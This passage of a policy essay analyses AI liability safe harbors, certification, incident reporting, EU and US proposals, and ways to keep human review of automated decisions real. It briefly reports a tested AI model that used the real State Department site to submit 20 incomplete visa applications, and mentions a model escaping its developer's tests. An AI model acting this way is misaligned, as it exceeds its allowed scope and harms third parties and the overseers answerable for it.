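Under Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private regulators, which must have technical expertise and be independent of the industry. Each regulator publishes its own safety and security standards, and developers choose whether to join and which regulator to use. The regulator audits a developer about once a year. While the developer remains certified, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its system can't sue the developer under tort law, which covers wrongful injury and loss.

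| Harm | Would certification protect the developer? |
|---|---|
| A customer uses the system to commit fraud | Yes |
| The same fraud, after reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct by the developer | No |
| A model escapes from the developer's own tests and defrauds people | No |
| A claim under civil rights or consumer protection law | No |
| A badly run data center explodes and damages a neighbor's house | No |

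Ball's main reason is that AI is becoming a foundation for other activities, like electricity or the telephone. Nobody expects a phone company to compensate the victims of a fraud committed by phone. Liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. Ball imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and starts selling it. If sellers had to pay for everything the drinkers later did, nobody would sell the water for long.

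The comparison with phone companies is only partly convincing. A phone company generally can't tell that a caller is lying, whereas an AI developer can train its system to refuse some requests and can monitor how customers use it. Ball lists usage monitoring among the safeguards that regulators might encourage, so the scheme depends on certification to replace the incentive that the liability shield removes.

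Ball also doubts that courts would produce sensible standards, because judges and juries lack expertise, similar injuries can lead to very different awards, and lawyers pursue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. A victim of a badly deployed Manus agent would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, whoever was at fault. Developers who release their models for anyone to run would be especially exposed, because a claimant could always argue that keeping the model private would have been safer.

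Lawsuits are expensive too. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about 50% of the money paid in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. This gap is a good argument for a compensation fund, but the proposal doesn't include one. Under it, a person who loses $100,000 to an AI-assisted fraud could sue only the fraudster, who may be abroad or have no money.

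The distinction between misuse and malfunction could also cause problems. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, a user with a vague goal sets off a hack that the AI system chose itself. A certified developer would be protected in such a case only if the hack counted as misuse. The victim might then struggle to recover damages from anyone, because jurors may be lenient with the user too.

To discourage leniency, Ball would let the commission revoke a private regulator's licence, which would remove protection from every developer that regulator had certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a regulator that tolerated careless ones. The threat is most believable when there are many regulators. If one had certified most of the leading developers, officials might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits. Ball says developers change their models almost weekly, so a model could be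 updated about 50 times between annual audits. A regulator would therefore have to judge a company's procedures or monitor it continuously, which Ball expects AI to make cheaper.

Ball suggests that the full safe harbor could apply only below some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers might get a rebuttable presumption or no protection. Illinois's SB 3444 would do nearly the reverse by protecting developers against claims over the largest disasters. A company that would go bankrupt in such a disaster already escapes part of the cost, and the bill would remove what is left of the incentive that liability gives it to prevent one. The best justification for the bill is that regulators should handle risks this large, but a duty to publish a safety report falls far short of regulation.

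Ball has also drafted a bill that relies more on courts. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is intended to reinforce the common law as a way to hold AI companies accountable, while using a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of regulations.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Supporters of early protection can point to benefits lost because companies fear being sued. Suppose a diagnostic system would prevent 200 serious errors a year and cause 20 new ones (invented figures). A hospital worried about lawsuits may decline to buy it, because the 20 patients it harms can sue, while the 200 it would have helped can't sue over the hospital's refusal. Courts could take years to clarify the law, because most cases settle or are dismissed, as Ball notes, and so set no precedent. Ball also describes how vaccine makers, day care centers and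 others struggled to get insurance in the 1980s because liability had become so unpredictable. With a safe harbor, a company would at least know in advance what it has to do.

Opponents can reply that somebody has to find out whether the true figures are 200 and 20, or 20 and 200. Lawsuits help, as they did with the crash data in the Key Largo case, and so do insurers that expect to pay claims. If a shield ends cases before claimants can demand records, companies have less reason to collect them and the public is less likely to see them. Ball acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote, noting that a damage threshold would be hard to apply because damages are difficult to estimate without the litigation the proposal is meant to avoid.

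Both arguments are stronger for some systems than for others. Fear of lawsuits matters most when a system is clearly better than the person it would replace, which is also when it could most easily pass a test. A temporary shield that required a company to measure its errors would answer much of the objection, if an independent reviewer examined the results before the shield was renewed.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

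Utah has tried something close to this. In October 2026 it began letting an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system chooses from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

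Utah's 2024 AI law lets the state sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies that want to test a product. These can reduce fines, give a company time to correct a violation before any penalty, and set other terms to suit the product. Nolla presumably benefits most from permission for software to do something the law normally reserves for licensed prescribers. These agreements concern the state's own rules, so a patient injured by a prescription should still be able to sue.

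Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong and each patient received one prescription, there would be about a 61% chance of finding no serious error among the first 500 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since few of them can do lasting damage, but the same schedule would be too short for a drug with rare, deadly side effects. Utah also lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, which have a wider range of possible harms.

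### Protection for reporting incidents

Governments can also offer a narrower shield to companies that disclose what went wrong. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During testing, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications over two periods in May and August.

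The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by warning that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that it would not tolerate delays (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

A month later the task force reportedly tried an incentive instead. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, reports that the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story based on a statement from an administration spokesperson, supports only part of this. It describes a discussion of how to get critical infrastructure providers,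 such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, but it doesn't mention a 12-month period or protection for AI developers.

The White House does not appear to have published the advice, and Emergent attributes it to an unnamed official, so the broader version remains unconfirmed. The difference matters because a bank reporting an attack is usually its victim, while an AI developer may be reporting harm that its own product did to others. Even in Emergent's version, the limit applies to regulators and would not stop injured people from suing, and they might use the company's report as evidence.

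A 2015 law already provides some protection for sharing information about cyberattacks. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the law expires on December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035.

A reporting shield can lead companies to disclose more incidents but do less to prevent them. Suppose, using invented figures, that regulators discover 20% of the incidents companies hide, and the fine is $10 million whether or not the company reported the incident. Hiding an incident costs $2 million on average and reporting it costs $10 million, so companies hide them. If the fine for reported incidents falls to $1 million, companies will report them, but they will have less reason to prevent them because each one now costs $1 million instead of $2 million.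 A fine of $1.9 million would still make reporting cheaper than hiding and would preserve nearly all of the original incentive to prevent incidents.

The October threat could in principle have the same effect without any shield. If the fine for hiding an incident were above $50 million, hiding one would cost a company more than $10 million on average. The threat works only if outsiders find enough of the hidden incidents. According to the Express Tribune, AI companies disclosed some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

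### Proposals for more liability

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new AI rules. This makes shields riskier, because if lawsuits are the main safeguard and a shield blocks them, there may be no regulator to step in. Eastland also notes that courts have few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so it is unclear how much existing law covers.

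Some legislators want the law to favor victims. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft released in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents, whereas Ball's proposal would remove many of their claims. The same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

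The AI LEAD Act, the 2025 bill that would restrict liability waivers, would also classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would go further by voiding contracts in which a developer of advanced AI passes its liability to another business and by ruling out the defence that a model "acted on its own". Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that jurors might find that defence appealing.

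Congress could also limit liability indirectly by overriding state law. A House draft from June 2026 would block for three years any state laws on developing AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty to design advanced models to prevent catastrophes, along with a power to block unsafe releases and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). How far such a law would shield developers depends on whether it overrides only AI statutes or also ordinary negligence claims, which rest mostly on state court decisions.

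The European Union has gone further towards liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death, injury, or damage to private property or data, even if it took reasonable care. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The presumption against companies that withhold their records gives them a reason to keep good ones, as did Colorado's presumption in favor of companies that documented their care.

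The manufacturer can still escape liability in most cases by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The Directive also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a tenant rejected because of a biased score couldn't use it. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring such claims by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of a duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A rejected tenant in Europe must therefore rely on national law and existing rules against discrimination.

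## Which conditions keep people checking

Most of the AI safe harbors proposed since 2025 are conditional on companies providing documents, certification or reports. Companies will usually meet such a condition in the cheapest way available, so it improves checking only if a sham check doesn't satisfy it or costs more than a real one.

### Human review

The most popular condition is that a person reviews the system's decisions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI. The condition rewards a company for employing reviewers, even if they only click "approve". Even reviewers who try hard miss many errors because of automation bias.

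Wrong suggestions from an automated system can greatly reduce experts' accuracy. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. But the product was fictitious, and a real system that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long.

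Training doesn't seem to be enough to keep people checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose suggestions contained planted errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than doctors whose suggestions were all accurate. Part of that gap may exist because accurate suggestions helped the second group, not because errors misled the first.

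Other studies find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. That figure understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

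Some people are also more likely than others to follow incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 9.0% of a sample of the general public did so, compared with 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets' training may have helped, or the academy may attract and select more careful people.

Automation bias also appears to depend on accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. This suggests that liability for wrong decisions could improve review. Money alone may not improve it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Offering the most accurate 10% a bonus of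 £0.75 made no difference, perhaps because the bonus was too small or because people were already doing their best.

In the same experiment, some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, which made disagreeing take more effort. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. It would still be better to make agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing where missing an error does more harm than raising a false alarm, as with a false debt on a credit file.

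*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 of these policies and concludes that people generally can't do the oversight required of them. Green also argues that the policies make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid blame. He proposes instead that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval.

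Fallible reviewers can still be worth paying for, though Green is right that review needs supporting evidence. At the prices in the worked example from economic theory, review saves more than it costs if it catches more than about 13% of the machine's errors.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act names automation bias but only obliges developers of high-risk systems to help reviewers stay aware of it. The bias arises in the organization that deploys the system, where workload and management also affect it. Regulators would also struggle to prove that the bias had occurred, because often nobody knows what the right decision was. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed these duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

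### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled these reviews. Its PxDx system compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

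Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor signed 121,000 of the denials.

Before PxDx, the cost of review protected some patients. Processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims. Nominal review removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

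Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says that PxDx speeds up payments and reviews claims only after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. Alan Muney, a former executive who helped create the system, argued that it cheaply identifies claims Cigna has a right to deny. If the list is accurate, opening every file would cost more and change few decisions.

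But Cigna would learn little from patients about the list's accuracy, because it expected only 5% of them to appeal. One patient who appealed, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, needed seven months to get a $350 vitamin D test covered, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. ProPublica later reported that about 80% of a different set of Cigna denials, for treatments that need approval in advance, were overturned. A member of Congress asked whether PxDx denials would be overturned as often, but those figures can't establish that.

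Federal law limits what a health plan can be made to pay for wrongly denying coverage. Most privately insured Americans get their insurance through an employer, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most of those plans. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that ERISA overrides state-law claims over a plan's refusal to cover treatment. A patient can recover the unpaid benefit and sometimes legal fees, but generally not punitive damages or compensation for an injury the denial caused.

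Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 tests worth $350 each, and five patients appeal and win. The insurer pays $1,750 and keeps $33,250. Even if all 100 patients won, it would pay only the $35,000 it already owed, plus any legal costs. This gives insurers a clear reason to review too little, though nobody seems to have shown that ERISA caused the quick denials. Researchers could compare review times for employer plans with those for plans people buy themselves, where state law can allow larger awards.

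Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their plans said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In a preliminary ruling in March 2025, the judge refused to accept that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that these claims could make Cigna change its practices, while separate claims could make it pay the benefits. A rule that says who must decide may therefore be harder to satisfy by clicking a button than one that only requires review.

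### Detecting nominal review

A regulator could look for review in name only by measuring how often reviewers overrule the system, how long they take, or whether they catch planted errors.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the worked example, the machine got 60 of every 1,000 decisions wrong and careful reviewers caught 40 of those errors, so they would overrule about 4% of decisions. A reviewer who overruled 40 decisions at random would have the same rate, but would fix two or three mistakes and create about 38 new ones. A rate near zero is suspicious unless the system is almost perfect, but setting a target rate would lead reviewers to overrule decisions just to meet it.

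Very short review times are better evidence, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's internal dashboards allowed four minutes for an approval in advance, according to an article on the website of PNHP, an advocacy group. A doctor who worked at Cigna recalled colleagues saying that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

A long review isn't necessarily a good one. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure, whether or not they judged it correctly. However, the people who took longest over the whole task did somewhat better in a statistical model that adjusted for other differences. People could also easily fake compliance with a required minimum review time.

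Planted errors, suggested earlier for studying hospitals and platforms, are a more direct test. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. Suppose a regulator plants 50 errors a year and requires reviewers to catch at least 25. A team that catches two-thirds of errors on average would pass more than 99% of the time, and one that catches 30% would pass less than 1%.

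The result depends on which errors the regulator plants. Beck's participants caught 82% of simple slips such as wrong digits, but 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for the figures. A company that chose its own test errors could choose easy ones. The result also depends on how often errors appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

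Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the machine's. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) describes research suggesting that doctors are more likely to ignore wrong advice if they have already made an initial assessment. Deciding first also creates a record of who changed their mind and whether they were right to, as in the pathology study. But the reviewer has to do the whole job, which removes much of the saving from automation. Doing this for only a random sample of cases would be cheaper.

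### Independent audits

An audit condition rewards a company for letting an outsider test its system. The company can meet the condition without a thorough test by hiring a lenient auditor or limiting what the auditor sees, or it can argue that the rule doesn't apply.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits but offers no safe harbor. It still shows how companies respond to an audit requirement. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but no result disqualifies the tool.

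For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose staff nominally review every score can claim that the law doesn't apply. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

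A further problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later paid them more for accuracy.

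These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The better audits also led plants to pollute less. The researchers made several changes at once, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a decision to refuse someone a loan.

### Following a recognised standard

Some safe harbors protect a company that follows an established standard. They reward only the precautions in the standard. A company can write policies that match the standard and then not follow them.

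Several US states limit a business's liability for data breaches if it maintains a cybersecurity program. Under Ohio's 2018 law, a business sued over a breach has a defence if its written security program reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Connecticut's 2021 law blocks only punitive damages. Texas's 2025 law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and requires little more than password rules and staff training from the smallest. Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024, partly out of concern that it would leave consumers' data less secure.

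There appears to be no good study of whether these laws reduced breaches or increased security spending. A simple comparison between states would be hard to trust, because a large company usually runs one security system nationwide and courts have rarely had to decide whether a program qualifies. The laws put the burden of proof on the business, which gives it a reason to keep records.

In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in a few specialties defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines, while patients couldn't use a doctor's departure from the guidelines against the doctor. Doctors hardly ever used the defense. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) later reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a guideline safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only 1% of them, so such a defense is unlikely to change how doctors practice.

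Changing the standard of care for everyone seems to have a larger effect. Some states switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. Michael Frakes (2013) found that the rate of caesarean births in those states then moved towards the national average, rising in some and falling in others, and closed 30–50% of the gap. Doctors therefore respond to the legal definition of good care, and a standard that accepted nominal review of AI would probably spread nominal review just as effectively.

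### Records and incident reports

A condition that requires logs or disclosure rewards a company for keeping evidence. The evidence matters most for claims the shield doesn't cover, such as fraud, gross negligence or discrimination. Without records, a claimant may be unable to show that one of these exceptions applies.

In the Cigna lawsuit, the judge dismissed three patients' breach-of-duty claims after a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx hadn't handled their denials. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, though the judge let them try again. A log sent with each denial, recording which system flagged it and how long the doctor spent on it, would have settled the question at the start. Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), but the trial isn't due until November 30,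 2027, more than four years after the patients sued.

A company can satisfy a logging rule with records that are accurate but useless, such as "reviewed by: medical director". The rule should therefore require records to include the system's output, the reviewer's decision, the time spent and what the reviewer could see. It should also describe the process it covers rather than rely on a label such as "algorithm". In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", so companies might dispute whether a rule limited to "algorithms" covers their systems.

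Incident reports can also help other companies find the same fault. But, as with the RISE Act's disclosure rule, a company that must report only the errors it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Planted errors and random samples reduce this problem because they produce results whether or not the company wants them.

### Limits on the shield

A legislature can also keep people checking by ending the shield's protection once a company knows about an error. Utah's cybersecurity law, for example, denies protection to a business that had actual notice of a threat and didn't act in a reasonable time. This gives companies a reason to fix known problems, but a company could avoid notice by making complaints difficult to file. It could also give in to every complaint without investigating if that is cheap, as copyright takedowns have shown. A lender has more reason to investigate because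 accepting every disputed application would be expensive.

Liability shields also commonly exclude gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. This should deter a company from signing denials in bulk. It does little about a reviewer who spends two minutes on a file that needs ten, because a court would probably call that ordinary carelessness. Companies would then have a reason to check files just carefully enough to avoid gross negligence.

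Partial liability avoids that sharp line because the company still pays something for every error, but its share of the damages has to be large enough to make review worthwhile. In the worked example, review saves the company money once 20% of victims sue successfully, and a shield that halved damages would raise that threshold to 40%. Partial liability suits areas where victims notice their losses and have lawyers, and would be weak in tenant screening or consumer credit.

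An expiry date gives a company a reason to collect evidence that might persuade legislators to renew the shield, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will look at that evidence. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear industry's liability for ten years, to help it get started. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. A shield that lapses unless an independent body publishes specified results would be harder to renew by habit.

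### Penalties and insurance for human backup

Two September 2026 papers by Andreas Bauer model ways to show that a firm still has people who can catch a machine's errors. A client can't judge this from the work alone, because an AI system can produce a polished report whether or not anyone competent checked it.

In Bauer's first paper, the firm promises to pay a penalty if an error gets through. A firm with capable reviewers expects to pay less often, so it can afford a promise that a careless firm can't. Because clients can't prove every failure, the penalty must be larger than the client's loss, by a factor of at least

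1 ÷ (θ × (1 − s))

where θ is the basic chance of proving a failure, and s is the reduction in that chance when the tools used to check the work rely on the same AI model and so make the same mistakes. If θ is 60% and s is 25%, the penalty must be at least 2.2 times the loss.

US courts generally won't enforce a contractual penalty above a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the promise would fail there. English courts may enforce one that protects a legitimate interest. In the model, English courts treat human backup as a legitimate interest only if clients are visibly paying for it, but clients won't pay until courts enforce the penalties. The market can therefore get stuck without credible promises. If insurers withdraw and firms can no longer afford large penalties, the market may still lack such promises after the insurers return.

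Bauer chose the model's values from legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Bauer also runs a compliance firm, as the paper discloses. Another limit is that rejected applicants for credit or housing have no contract with the firm in which to demand such a promise.

The second paper, Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, adds an insurer that covers part of the penalty. Ignoring the insurer's markup, the range of clients whom one promise can convince is proportional to

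W + qK

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's, and q is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals how good the firm's reviewers are. Suppose the firm has $1 million and the insurer $5 million. If the insurer never looks, the total is 1, the same as with no insurer. If its audits succeed half the time, the total is 3.5, and if they always succeed it is 6.

The model assumes only two kinds of firm, one standard promise, and people who don't mind risk. It also shares its author and framework with the first paper, so the two aren't independent evidence. Still, its main result is plausible. A safe harbor that requires only insurance rewards companies for buying a policy, even from an insurer that asks no questions. A better condition would require the insurer to audit the reviewers and charge more when they perform badly. Such an insurer may be hard to find, because some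 general liability policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026.

### A safe harbor for a lender

Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a year and refuses 20,000 of them based on a purchased AI score. It could satisfy a human review condition by having one employee approve the refusals in batches. It could satisfy an audit condition with a developer-funded study of other lenders' customers. A defence like the one HUD proposed in 2019 for users of standard third-party models might not require the lender to examine the score at all.

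A legislature could instead offer to halve the damages a lender owes for carelessly refusing a loan, on these terms:

1. Each year, an auditor tests the score on the lender's own applicants and publishes the error rates. The regulator chooses the auditor and pays from a fund to which all protected lenders contribute.
2. The regulator picks 1,000 refusals at random. A reviewer decides each one from the file before seeing the score, and the lender records both answers.
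3. The regulator secretly adds 50 applications containing errors to the reviewers' ordinary work. The reviewers must catch at least half.
4. A refused applicant can see the data behind the decision and ask for a new one from a person who has the time and authority to reverse it.
5. When the lender learns of an error, it has 30 days to correct it and look for the same error in other files. After that it owes full damages for any harm the error causes.
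6. The lender keeps its records for five years and gives an applicant who sues the ones that concern the case. If they are missing, the court presumes that they would have helped the applicant.
7. The lender has insurance that covers these claims, from an insurer that sees the test results and sets its price by them.
8. The protection doesn't cover discrimination, gross negligence or false records. It ends after four years unless the legislature renews it after the regulator has published the results.

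The planted errors should be factual, such as a stranger's debt or an income with a missing digit, because nobody can know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To learn whether the score itself is too strict, the auditor could have the lender approve some applicants just below the cut-off. If the lender made 200 such loans of $1,000 each and 15% of the borrowers repaid nothing, the test would cost $30,000 in lost principal, minus the interest the other borrowers paid.

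The random reviews are fairly cheap. At half an hour each and $40 an hour, 1,000 a year would cost $20,000, or 40 cents per application. A lender could try to cheat by training staff to recognise the planted files or by sending those files to its best reviewers. The regulator can make this harder by building the files from real past applications and checking the logs to see who received them.

A bigger problem is that the lender might not want the safe harbor. If it expects to pay $30,000 a year in damages, halving them saves $15,000, which is less than the random reviews alone would cost. Most refused applicants never sue, so many lenders would be in this position and would keep using the score without the safe harbor. To change that, the legislature would have to make claims easier to bring or require every lender to run the tests.
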